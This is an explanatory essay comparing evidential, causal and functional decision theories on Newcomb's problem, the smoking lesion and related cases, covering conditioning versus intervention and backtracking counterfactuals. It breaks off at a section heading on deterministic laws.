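# How Problem Framing Settles Disputes Between Decision Theories

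## What does it mean to hold something fixed when choosing?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when she is unsure what will result. Its main schools broadly agree that she should weight the value of each option's possible results by their probabilities, add these up, and take the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement hardly matters for most everyday choices, but it leads to opposite advice in a small family of thought experiments (Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging) in which someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction.

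The schools may partly be answering different questions. To compare options, an agent has to imagine the world going differently, and the wording of a problem seldom settles how much of the world should change along with her choice. A *framing choice* is a modeling decision that the problem's wording leaves open and that can change which act a theory recommends.

Ordinary conversation already leaves this kind of thing open. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, adapts an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A woman stands on top of a building with no safety net below. A friend remarks that if she were to jump, she would die. She answers that she has no death wish: if she were to jump, there would be a net, and she would live. Both sentences are counterfactuals, statements about what would be the case if something were different, and on their face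 they contradict each other. Yet neither speaker seems to have said anything false. Gallow's explanation is that they keep different facts constant. The friend holds fixed the missing net and asks what a jump would bring about. The woman holds fixed her wish to live and asks what would have to be true already for her to jump. Hers is a backtracking counterfactual, one on which the past would also have been different if the present act had been. (Jackson was less generous, and thought that her sentence, read as a counterfactual, was false.)

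If she were actually deciding whether to jump, she should listen to the friend. It is easy to hold the wrong thing fixed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who does. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His error is to hold the exam result fixed while he varies whether he studies. Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give numbers for a similar case. Suppose passing is 90% likely if he studies and 20% likely if he doesn't, and the outcomes are worth 5 (pass without studying), 1 (pass after studying), −2 (fail without studying) and −8 (fail after studying). Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study.

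Everyone accepts that verdict. The student may treat a fact as settled only if it is independent of what he does, and the exam result is not. But "independent" has more than one meaning. An act can be good evidence about a fact that is causally independent of it, meaning that the act does nothing to bring the fact about. Schwarz observes that the two oldest schools accuse each other of something like the student's mistake.

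### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. Nobody can now change the contents. Nozick described the forecast as "almost certainly" correct, and later writers often set the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The agent knows all of this and cares only about how much money she gets.

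| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, taking two boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But if we compare the likely cells, top left and bottom right, taking one box pays $999,000 more than taking two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate among philosophers without a consensus on which comparison should govern the choice.

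Neal also lists conditions that most discussions leave unstated. The predictor must be 99% accurate separately among people who take one box and among people who take two. Otherwise, if 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor with no skill could reach 99% accuracy by always forecasting "both". Nothing the agent notices about herself while she deliberates should change her estimate of how likely the forecast is to match her choice. She also plays only once, so she has no reputation to build for later rounds.

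People do not meet such predictors in daily life, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems might, because other agents can copy or inspect their code.

### Conditioning, intervening and choosing a policy

The dispute depends on a distinction from statistics between conditioning and intervening. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather raises both. Someone who wants to know about crime when sales are low can look through the records for days on which few people bought ice cream. Those days were mostly cool, so she will find less crime. This is *conditioning*, which means updating on a fact as ordinary evidence and keeping its correlations with its causes. Or she can close every ice cream shop in the city. Crime will not change, since the closures don't affect the weather.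 This is *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside and so cutting its link to its usual causes. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain that conditioning only narrows attention to some of the cases, while intervening changes the system itself. They write an intervention as do(X = x).

An agent can apply either operation to her own act. She can also apply them to her *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make ("if it is raining, take the umbrella; if not, leave it"). MacDermott and colleagues use these ingredients to express three decision theories in one notation, which in slightly simplified symbols is:

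- Evidential decision theory (EDT): E[U | D = d, Obs = o]
- Causal decision theory (CDT): E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]
- Functional decision theory (FDT): E[U | do(Rule = r)]

E[…] is the expected value, or probability-weighted average, of the first term in the brackets. U is utility, a number for how good the result is, measured here in dollars. The vertical bar means "given". D is the agent's decision, and d is one of the options open to her. Obs is what she observes before choosing, and o is the particular observation she makes. Rule is her decision rule, or policy, and r is one candidate for it. She calculates the expected utility of every available d, or every r, and chooses the one with the highest value. In Newcomb's problem she sees nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so the observation term doesn't affect her choice, but it matters when the boxes are transparent.

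A diagram shows why the three formulas can give different answers. One arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to her decision, because the rule produces the decision. Another runs from the rule to the prediction, because the predictor has worked out what kind of chooser she is. Arrows also run from the decision and the prediction to the payoff. When we condition on the decision, the fact that she takes one box is evidence about her rule, and therefore about the prediction and the payoff. Intervening on the decision removes the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is no longer evidence about the prediction. Intervening on the rule changes the decision and the prediction together.

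### The three calculations

An evidential decision theorist conditions on each act in turn. The chance of a million is 99% given that she takes one box and 1% given that she takes two.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. With these payoffs, that choice has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

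A causal decision theorist starts with her credence, p, that the million is in the box. Her act cannot alter the contents, so she uses the same p for both options.

One box: p × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000p

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes wins by $1,000 whatever p is. Given the predictor's record, if she expects to take both boxes she should set p near 0.01, which makes one box worth $10,000 and both worth $11,000. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972 and one of the earliest statements of the causal approach, cheerfully accepted that a rational person who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is missing. He saw no reason for regret, since a different choice would have changed the fair betting odds but not the facts. When an act is merely a sign of something good, he wrote, "only an ostrich" would count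 that as a reason to perform it.

FDT is the newest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, ask the agent to choose as if she were selecting the output of her decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or modelled. Their comparison is with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine one of them giving a different correct answer. A good predictor has, in effect, a second calculator running the agent's own sum. So when she imagines her procedure concluding "one box", she imagines the forecast agreeing with it, and the totals are again $990,000 and $11,000. She takes one box. (In Yudkowsky and Soares's own formula the agent intervenes on her procedure's output for the input she actually has, whereas MacDermott and colleagues let her select the whole rule. With nothing to observe,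 the two versions coincide.)

FDT's figures match those of EDT, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In the usual version, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, very often, lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the case to explain what the formulas measure in a population. Conditioning compares people who in fact smoke with people who in fact do not, while intervening compares a situation in which everyone smokes with one in which nobody does. On the standard reading, an evidential theorist abstains because smoking would be bad news, and a causal theorist smokes. A functional theorist also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so she keeps its probability the same whichever choice she considers. Some evidential theorists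 amend their theory so that it permits smoking too, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the amended versions also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

FDT's proponents admit that it requires supposing mathematical impossibilities, such as that a procedure returns "two boxes" when it in fact returns "one box". Nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow from such a supposition. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that the quantities in EDT could be estimated by watching similar people choose, and those in CDT by running an experiment that assigned acts at random in a way the predictor could not foresee. They know of no procedure, even in principle, for estimating the quantities in FDT.

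### Four framing choices

All three theories maximise expected utility and, in this problem, count the same dollars. The causal decision theorist James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote with approval, concluded that such theories differ over the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts, not over what is valuable. That perspective involves three choices, and a fourth arises when people compare how well the theories do.

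*What is varied* is the thing an agent imagines to be different when she compares options: a single act, a policy, or the output of an algorithm. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a published chat between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead asked how many extra votes a candidate gains when one supporter decides to turn out. The answer is one if only her act varies, but it could be more if the conclusion of everyone who reasons as she does varies. Abram Demski replied that the distinction usually makes little practical difference, because very few voters are moved by such considerations.

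The facts *held fixed* in a choice are those the chooser treats as the same under every option. The student treated his exam result as the same whether or not he studied, and the woman on the roof treated her wish to live as the same whatever she did.

The *point of evaluation* is the state of information from which the agent computes an option's expected value. Schwarz imagines a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. Schwarz argues that this supports two-boxing, since the agent knows in advance what a fully informed adviser would tell her. An evidential theorist can answer that the agent has to choose from her own state of information, in which the contents are still uncertain. An *updateless* agent uses even less information, judging a policy by its expected value before she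 takes any observation into account. Demski called it a basic problem for that approach to say how much information she should set aside.

Scoring the theories also requires a *comparison class*, the set of agents, runs or possible worlds over which someone counts results. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but it does not follow that a business-class ticket would make anyone rich. Schwarz gives this as the two-boxer's reply to the observation that one-boxers generally go home with more money. Whether the analogy holds depends on which agents we should compare, and writers often do not specify this. Sjölander complains that writers regularly declare one decision theory better than another without defining good performance.

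We need to test case by case whether these four choices explain the disputes or only restate them. A causal theorist can agree on every detail of the boxes and on what each formula computes, and still insist that only one formula computes what a rational agent should care about.

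## Do one-boxers and two-boxers model the same problem?

Philosophers are still split over Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,071 people who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% favoured one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

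Readers of Scientific American had leaned the other way, towards taking one box. Gardner gave his 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, over to Nozick, who had read more than 650 pages of letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Another 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five recommended cheating.

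A split like this, over two options and four payoffs, raises the suspicion that the two sides are not working on the same problem.

### Two tables for one story

Nozick printed two payoff tables in that article. One matches the table given earlier, with a column for each prediction. Taking both boxes *dominates* in that table, meaning it pays more in every column. The other table sorts the same four outcomes by whether the prediction is correct.

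| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither option dominates. One box pays $999,000 more if the forecast is right, and two boxes pay $1,001,000 more if it is wrong.

Many of the letter writers chose between the tables by the rule that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the probabilities of the columns do not depend on the act. The probability of the million depends heavily on what the agent takes, so dominance reasoning does not apply to the table of forecasts. It could apply to the table whose columns are whether the forecast is right or wrong, because the forecast is 99% likely to be right whatever she takes. But neither act dominates in that table, so she has to calculate the expected payoffs, which favor taking one box.

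Nozick had stated this rule in 1969 and then rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S had an inherited disease that kills people in their middle thirties, and whoever inherits the gene for it also inherits a bent for scholarship. T had neither. The man slightly prefers an academic career to professional baseball. But an academic career would be evidence that S was his father, so he takes up baseball to avoid the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's career is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it. Nozick concluded that a correlation between acts and states is not enough to set dominance aside, and that the acts must influence the states.

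Only the table of forecasts passes the test of influence. Suppose the predictor has forecast one box. If the agent takes one box she makes the forecast right, and if she takes both she makes it wrong, so her act determines which column of the other table she is in. Each table passes one test of independence and fails the other, so the agent has to decide which kind of independence matters before she can pick a table, and the two sides already disagreed about that. An evidential theorist doesn't need the second table, because she can apply her usual conditional probabilities to the table of forecasts and still conclude that taking one box is better.

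Nozick did not think the case of the man with two possible fathers settles Newcomb's problem. He warned that whatever makes one case easy and another hard might also be a reason to answer them differently.

The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a more basic complaint in 1975, which Schmidtz and Wright report in a footnote in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. If we are told that a predictor is right 90% of the time, we may naturally take this to mean that 90% of its forecasts come true. But the evidential calculation needs the share of one-boxers, and the share of two-boxers, whose choice the predictor foresaw. Levi proved that the share of forecasts that come true does not determine these two shares.

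The gap can be large enough to change the answer. Suppose that 100,000 people play, and the predictor forecasts that 10 will take one box and 99,990 will take both. Nine of the 10 take one box and 89,991 of the others take both, so forecasts of either kind are right 90% of the time. But only nine of the 10,008 people who take one box find the million, so one-boxers average about $899. The 89,992 who take both boxes average about $1,011. An evidential theorist who knew these figures would take both boxes.

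Levi was right that the story is incomplete as people often tell it, but the gap is easy to fill. Neal's version supplies the missing numbers by making the predictor 99% accurate among one-boxers and also among two-boxers. People who accept that version still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

### Two games that cannot be merged

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In their view, Newcomb's wording fits both games, and each game has a single correct answer.

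Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. The joint distribution P(y, g) gives a probability to each of the four combinations. Probability theory offers two ways of writing it as a product:

- P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y)
- P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g)

A reader whom Wolpert and Benford name Fearful starts from P(g | y) P(y). He takes the predictor's skill to mean that the predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of each guess given each choice, and that Fearful cannot change it. Fearful sets P(y), his probabilities of taking one box and of taking two. If the predictor is perfect, g always equals y, so Fearful's best strategy is to take one box with certainty, and he collects $1,000,000.

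The other reader, Realist, starts from P(y | g) P(g). The predictor has already set P(g), so Realist cannot affect it. He chooses freely and without knowing the guess, which he takes to mean that he can set P(y | g) to any distribution that is the same for both values of g. If he takes both boxes, his expected payoff is $1,000 × P(g = both) + $1,001,000 × P(g = one). That is $1,000 more than he would expect from one box, whatever P(g) is, so he takes both.

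Could a single game give the predictor Fearful's kind of control and the agent Realist's kind? Wolpert and Benford prove that it could not. Suppose the predictor guesses correctly with probability α, greater than ½, whichever choice the agent makes. Suppose also that she takes both boxes with probability z and one box with probability 1 − z. Then the odds that she takes both boxes rather than one are

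- αz to (1 − α)(1 − z), if the predictor guessed "both"
- (1 − α)z to α(1 − z), if the predictor guessed "one"

Realist thinks he can choose independently of the guess, so his odds of taking both boxes must be the same whichever guess was made. If z is strictly between 0 and 1, the two odds are equal only when α² = (1 − α)², which means α = ½. For example, if α = 0.99 and an agent takes both boxes three-quarters of the time, the probability that she takes both is about 99.7% given a guess of "both" and about 2.9% given a guess of "one". Realist's assumption requires both probabilities to be 75%.

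Most people choose outright rather than randomise. If an agent is certain to take one box, or certain to take two, her choice is trivially independent of the guess. But the conflict then reappears in P(g). With α = 0.99, P(g = one) is 0.99 if she settles on one box and 0.01 if she settles on two. She has in effect set P(g), which Realist thought was up to the predictor alone.

The proof works for every α above ½, so Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction "a red herring". Accuracy doesn't affect whether the games conflict, though Fearful does better with both boxes if the predictor's accuracy falls below 50.05%. The equations also stay the same if the "predictor" waits until after the choice and simply looks. Fearful then worries that the predictor can see him, and Realist has to believe that he can hide his choice completely. Wolpert and Benford (2013) kept all these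 results in the version published in Synthese.

Every joint distribution satisfies both equations, so writing down one rather than the other commits nobody to anything. Fearful and Realist differ in what they think they can set. Fearful holds the predictor's accuracy fixed as he compares his options, while Realist holds fixed the probability that the million is in the box. Which quantity to hold fixed is a framing choice. Wolpert and Benford say they can resolve the paradox without any concept of causation or free will, but it is hard to see what it means to "set" a probability without such a concept.

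### A cause behind both the choice and the forecast

With only two variables, neither Fearful nor Realist can represent why the choice and the forecast agree. In the usual story, they agree because the predictor has studied the agent, whose disposition explains both. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, treats this as the obvious hypothesis about the case.

Once we add the disposition, a single model yields both answers. Suppose that half of all players are disposed to take one box and half to take two, that everyone acts on her disposition, and that the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Given that a player takes one box, the probability of the million is 99%. If we intervene to make her take one box, we learn nothing about her disposition, and the probability stays at 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%. The expected values are:

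| | Conditioning on the act | Intervening on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

An evidential theorist using the left-hand column and a causal theorist using the right-hand one can agree on every arrow and every probability in the model, which counts against Wolpert and Benford's diagnosis. Their Realist also does not represent actual two-boxers well. Because Realist's choice is independent of the guess, he has to attribute the predictor's success to luck. Stalnaker, a two-boxer, did not attribute it to luck, and he was ready to bet that the million was missing.

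The standard story arguably already fixes the common-cause structure, and Wolpert and Benford come close to conceding this. They observe in a footnote that Fearful's game, put in causal terms, has the agent moving first and the predictor responding, which contradicts Newcomb's stipulation that the predictor moves first. Unless causes can work backwards, that stipulation means the choice can't cause the forecast. It is also implausible that the forecast causes the choice, since the agent doesn't know the forecast. The predictor's record is too good for coincidence, so the natural remaining explanation is that the choice and the forecast have a common cause.

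A player might still doubt the stipulation that her choice doesn't influence the contents of the opaque box. Schmidtz and Wright think this doubt is the heart of the controversy, because the causal set-up is as hidden from the player as the contents are. They imagine the box on a stage at the far end of an auditorium, with someone thumping around underneath and a predictor who also works as a stage magician. If the player's choice does influence the contents, with 99% reliability, she gains $979,000 by taking one box. If it doesn't, she loses $1,000. A causal theorist should therefore take one box if she thinks the probability of influence is above about 0.1%.

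That may explain some one-boxers, but others accept the stipulation. Viger, Hoefer and Viger treat the choice and the forecast as effects of a common cause, and argue for one-boxing on that basis. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball is in flight. A rational person's choice has to cohere with her other states of mind, and this coherence links her choice to the predictor's forecast. So people can agree on the causal diagram and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

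### One rule, two descriptions of the act

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed a way to reconcile the two sides that allows for the common cause. They suggest that both sides can follow the evidential theorist's rule, picking the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it, but that they differ over which event to condition on. An evidential theorist conditions on an act, such as taking one box, while a causal theorist conditions on an intervention that brings the act about from outside the system of causes in the model.

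The smoking lesion problem shows how this works. (The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking and lung cancer might share a genetic cause, but smoking does cause lung cancer.) Suppose half the population carries the lesion. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer. Of everyone else, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Within each group, smoking doesn't affect the risk of cancer. Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 1 and cancer −100.

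Four out of five smokers are carriers, so the probability of cancer given smoking is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Given not smoking, it is 26%. An agent who conditions on the act values smoking at 1 − 74 = −73 and abstaining at −26, so she abstains. If an experimenter instead picked people at random and paid them to smoke or not to smoke, smoking would be no evidence of a lesion, and the probability of cancer would be 50% in either group. An agent who conditions on such an intervention gets −49 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so she smokes. She uses the same formula both times, but in the first case she counts her choice as one more item in the population statistics, and in the second as something that reaches the situation from outside, like the experimenter's payment.

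Glymour and Meek did not say whether an agent should view her choice as an intervention. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, interprets them as saying that she should follow causal decision theory when she represents herself as intervening and evidential decision theory when she does not. Stern adds that she may reasonably be unsure whether she is intervening, in which case their rule gives her no good guidance. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended their approach to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers.

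In Newcomb's problem, the agent has little reason to think she is intervening, because an intervention would be uncorrelated with the prediction, and she knows that the predictor gets nearly everyone right. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, argues that the two-boxer can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous from the other factors in the model, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. She then admits that her choice is probably not genuine, but sets that possibility aside and decides as if it were. A one-boxer can reject this demanding idea of choice. The two sides would then agree on the formula but disagree about agency, and that dispute may be no easier to settle.

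Schwarz thinks the technical term "intervention" is misleading here. A model allows an intervention on the agent's choice only if the choice has some cause independent of her disposition, and it may not have one. Her disposition may fully determine what she does, while the predictor errs only because it reads the disposition imperfectly. She still has a decision to make, as does a robot, though almost nobody believes that robots have a will exempt from prior causes. An independent cause may also exist but be of the wrong kind. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. These are interventions in the technical sense, but she has no control over them, and she learns nothing about what to do by asking what would follow from one.

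### When an intervention is evidence

Even if choices are interventions, conditioning on them does not always give the causal theorist's verdict. Glymour and Meek rely on the causal Markov condition, an axiom of causal modelling which implies that two variables are statistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or someone has conditioned on an effect of both. An intervention has no causes inside the model, so it should be independent of everything it does not cause. Stern replies that this independence is plausible for objective chances but not for the credences of someone who is unsure what the chances are.

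His example has two weather forecasters. One gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a 0.8 chance each, and the other gives each a 0.4 chance. They agree that the two events are unconnected. You know one of them is right about the chances but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. Then you see rain in New Orleans. The rain doesn't affect the air in Shanghai, but it favours the first forecaster by two to one, so your credence in bad air should go up to about 0.67.

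Schwarz turns this into a decision. Add to the smoking structure an intervention I, which makes the agent smoke, and an outcome O that she cares about. She is certain that I has no effect on O. But she divides her credence equally between two hypotheses about the chances. On H1, I and O each have a chance of 0.9. On H2, each has a chance of 0.1. Both hypotheses treat I and O as independent. Before she considers intervening, her credence in O is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Conditional on I, it changes:

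- Cr(H1 | I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9
- Cr(H2 | I) = (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.1
- Cr(O | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she wants O, Glymour and Meek's rule gives her a reason to smoke in order to get it, although she is sure that smoking won't help. Causal theorists set out to avoid this kind of reasoning.

Stern finds another gap in cases of foreknowledge. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if the cause is their mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. The woman must decide whether to take up smoking, which she would find slightly unpleasant. Smoking cannot change the baby's genes. But low weight is a common effect of smoking and the condition, and she has already conditioned on it, so even an intervention to smoke would be evidence that the genes are healthy. Newcomb's problem involves no such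 foreknowledge, so two-boxers could dismiss this case as too unusual to matter, but they cannot dismiss uncertainty about chances in the same way.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, offers a repair. He borrows the idea of a *dependency hypothesis* from the philosopher David Lewis. This is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what the agent does, and Stern uses causal models for the purpose. The agent works out the value of each act separately within each model and then averages the results. In Schwarz's notation:

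EU(A) = Σ<sub>K</sub> Cr(K) Σ<sub>O</sub> Cr(O | do(A) & K) V(O)

K runs over the causal models that the agent takes seriously, O runs over the outcomes, and V(O) is the value of an outcome. The weights, Cr(K), are her present credences, which stay the same whichever act she considers. In Schwarz's example she keeps a weight of 0.5 on each hypothesis, so the probability of O is 0.5 whether or not she intervenes.

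Schwarz answers that this repair makes the interventions redundant. The box is empty under one hypothesis and full under the other. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under each, whether the agent conditions on the ordinary act, A, or on do(A). Conditioning on A also avoids his worries about missing interventions and muscle twitches. The result is essentially the causal decision theory that Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in the early 1980s, with causal models to spell out its hypotheses.

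After a conversation with Stern, Schwarz partly withdrew this. Schwarz explains in *IDT again* that if a model makes it certain that the box is empty, the arrow from the forecast to the contents makes no difference, and modellers normally forbid such arrows. If the agent keeps to orthodox models and knows the predictor's success rate, she arguably has to treat Newcomb's problem as a single hypothesis. She then has nothing to average over, so she has a case for taking two boxes only if her choice is an intervention. She can hardly believe that it is, since she expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides. Schwarz concluded that even Stern's theory recommends acting on spurious correlations in Newcomb-type problems.

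Stern has since tried to rescue Glymour and Meek's original rule by saying more about what a choice is. In the example with 0.82, the intervention was evidence only because its chance differed between the two hypotheses. Had its chance been the same under both, it would not have been evidence for either, and the agent's credence in O would have stayed at 0.5. So Stern considers requiring that in a genuine choice the agent be certain of the chances of her own options. A stricter requirement, that all her options have equal chances, would also help him with the underweight baby. But people's upbringing or character often inclines them toward one option before they decide, and under the stricter requirement they would not be making a genuine choice. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern accepts that some readers will find these conditions too demanding, perhaps including the idea that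 choices are interventions. He does not object to that response, and suggests that it could be the start of a new argument against the causal theorist's advice.

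## If you had chosen otherwise, what else would have been different?

Suppose a player takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. What would she have got if she had taken only the opaque box? One answer is nothing, because the box was already empty when she chose. Another is a million dollars, because the predictor is nearly always right and would have foreseen that choice. Both answers make sense in ordinary English and fit the facts of the game, but they differ on what else would have changed along with her choice.

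### Two readings of one counterfactual

David Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague, and that in most conversations we settle the vagueness by keeping the past as it was. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out Lewis's account. To find out what would have happened if the player had taken one box, we consider the possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone) in which she does so, and pick out those most like the actual world. These worlds match the actual one until shortly before she chooses, then depart from it through some small change, and afterwards obey the laws of nature. The change itself may have to break a law, in which case philosophers call it a "miracle".

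Allan Gibbard and William Harper built a causal decision theory on this reading in 1978. The value of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ<sub>O</sub> Cr(A □→ O) V(O)

Here A □→ O means "if she were to do A, outcome O would result", Cr is her credence in that statement, and V(O) is the value of the outcome. The contents of the box were settled in the past, so her credence that she would find a million if she took one box is the same as her credence that the million is there. The same is true if she took both, so taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one.

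Other contexts call for a backtracking reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example from Kent Bach about a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. He went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. If he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. We can easily hear this as true, because we hold his habit fixed and let his bedtime vary.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem is one of these contexts, so we should hold the predictor's success fixed and let the forecast vary. If the player were to take one box, the predictor would have forecast that, and she would get $1,000,000. If she were to take both, the predictor would have forecast that, and she would get $1,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Gibbard and Harper's own formula, unchanged, gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two under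 this reading of the counterfactuals.

Horgan defended this reading by saying that the player has *act-independent knowledge* that the forecast will almost certainly match her choice, meaning that she knows this without relying on evidence about which choice she will make. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), who gives a detailed account of Horgan's essays, objects that nobody could have such knowledge, because the player would have to know both the forecast and the choice, or know of a mechanism connecting them, and such a mechanism would either leave her nothing to decide or leave the match in doubt. This objection seems too strong, since a reader can know that two copies of a newspaper have the same front page without having seen either, and the player's deliberation may be part of what the predictor has foreseen.

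Still, Horgan could not show that a two-boxer must accept his reading, and he called his 1985 paper on the subject *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate*. Two of his arguments, both about a predictor who never errs, show why. A two-boxer reasons that the box is either full or empty. If it is full, the player has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it is empty, she has the power to get $1,000 or nothing. Either way, taking both gets her the better result in her power. A one-boxer reasons that the player knows the forecast is right, so she lacks the power to falsify it. She has the power to get $1,000 by taking both or $1,000,000 by taking one, but not to get $1,001,000 or nothing. The first argument treats the contents of the box as beyond her power but not the accuracy of the forecast, and the second does the reverse.

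According to thiagovscoelho, Horgan concluded that the player may rationally ignore cases where the forecast is wrong, but he could not show that she must. The publisher's summary of Horgan's *Essays on Paradoxes* gives his later view that the ordinary concept of practical rationality contains standards that sometimes conflict directly. In this problem, the conflicting standards are expected utility and dominance.

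### The case for keeping the past fixed

Two-boxers can accept that backtracking counterfactuals can be true but say that they are useless for deciding what to do. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates the difference. Mostly rich people buy Rolexes, so learning that you owned one would give you evidence that you were rich. But buying a Rolex makes you poorer. Someone who wants to be rich but doesn't know how much money she has would be foolish to buy the watch on the grounds that if she were to buy it, she would have been rich all along.

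A one-boxer who agrees about the watch has to explain why backtracking is appropriate in cases with predictors but not in cases with luxury goods. Horgan's appeal to act-independent knowledge does not obviously explain this, since the watch buyer could also know in advance that purchases and wealth nearly always go together.

Lewis thought that one-boxers are persuaded by a different sort of conditional, the indicative "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire." *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts this and uses it against him. A one-boxer can grant that she would get $1,001,000 if she were to take both boxes, with the past held fixed, and add that if she does take both she will most likely get $1,000. The paper then argues that a counterfactual aim can justify an act only if it gives rise to an aim that can be stated without a counterfactual. Suppose a businessman wants only to do better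 than his rival would have done in his place. If he believes the rival would have made a million, he has a plain aim, to make more than a million, and a reason to reject an easy deal worth $900,000. A player who has decided on both boxes wants more than she would get from one. But she believes the opaque box is empty, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing, and she must admit that she will achieve this if she takes one box.

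A two-boxer has little reason to accept that principle. On her view, comparing two options is just comparing what would result from each, and she can act on that comparison without restating it in other terms. John Martin Fischer went further and argued that she could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still keep her dominance argument. Carlson (1998) replied in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this does not work.

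Two-boxers also have trouble saying what their preferred reading holds fixed. Schwarz, a convinced two-boxer, raises the problem of motives in a blog post, *Why would you do that?* Someone afraid of heights stays away from the edge of a cliff. If she would not have been afraid had she gone to the edge, the trip might have been pleasant, and the theory wrongly tells her to go. If she would still have been afraid, she would have walked there through some glitch in her brain, noticed, and turned round, which isn't the possibility she was wondering about. Gallow suggested in a comment that we silently presuppose certain things when we imagine an act, such as that the agent has some reason for it and carries it through. Schwarz was not convinced, because if she has no reason at all to go to the edge, it is unclear what she would be thinking as she walks there.

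### When the laws are deterministic

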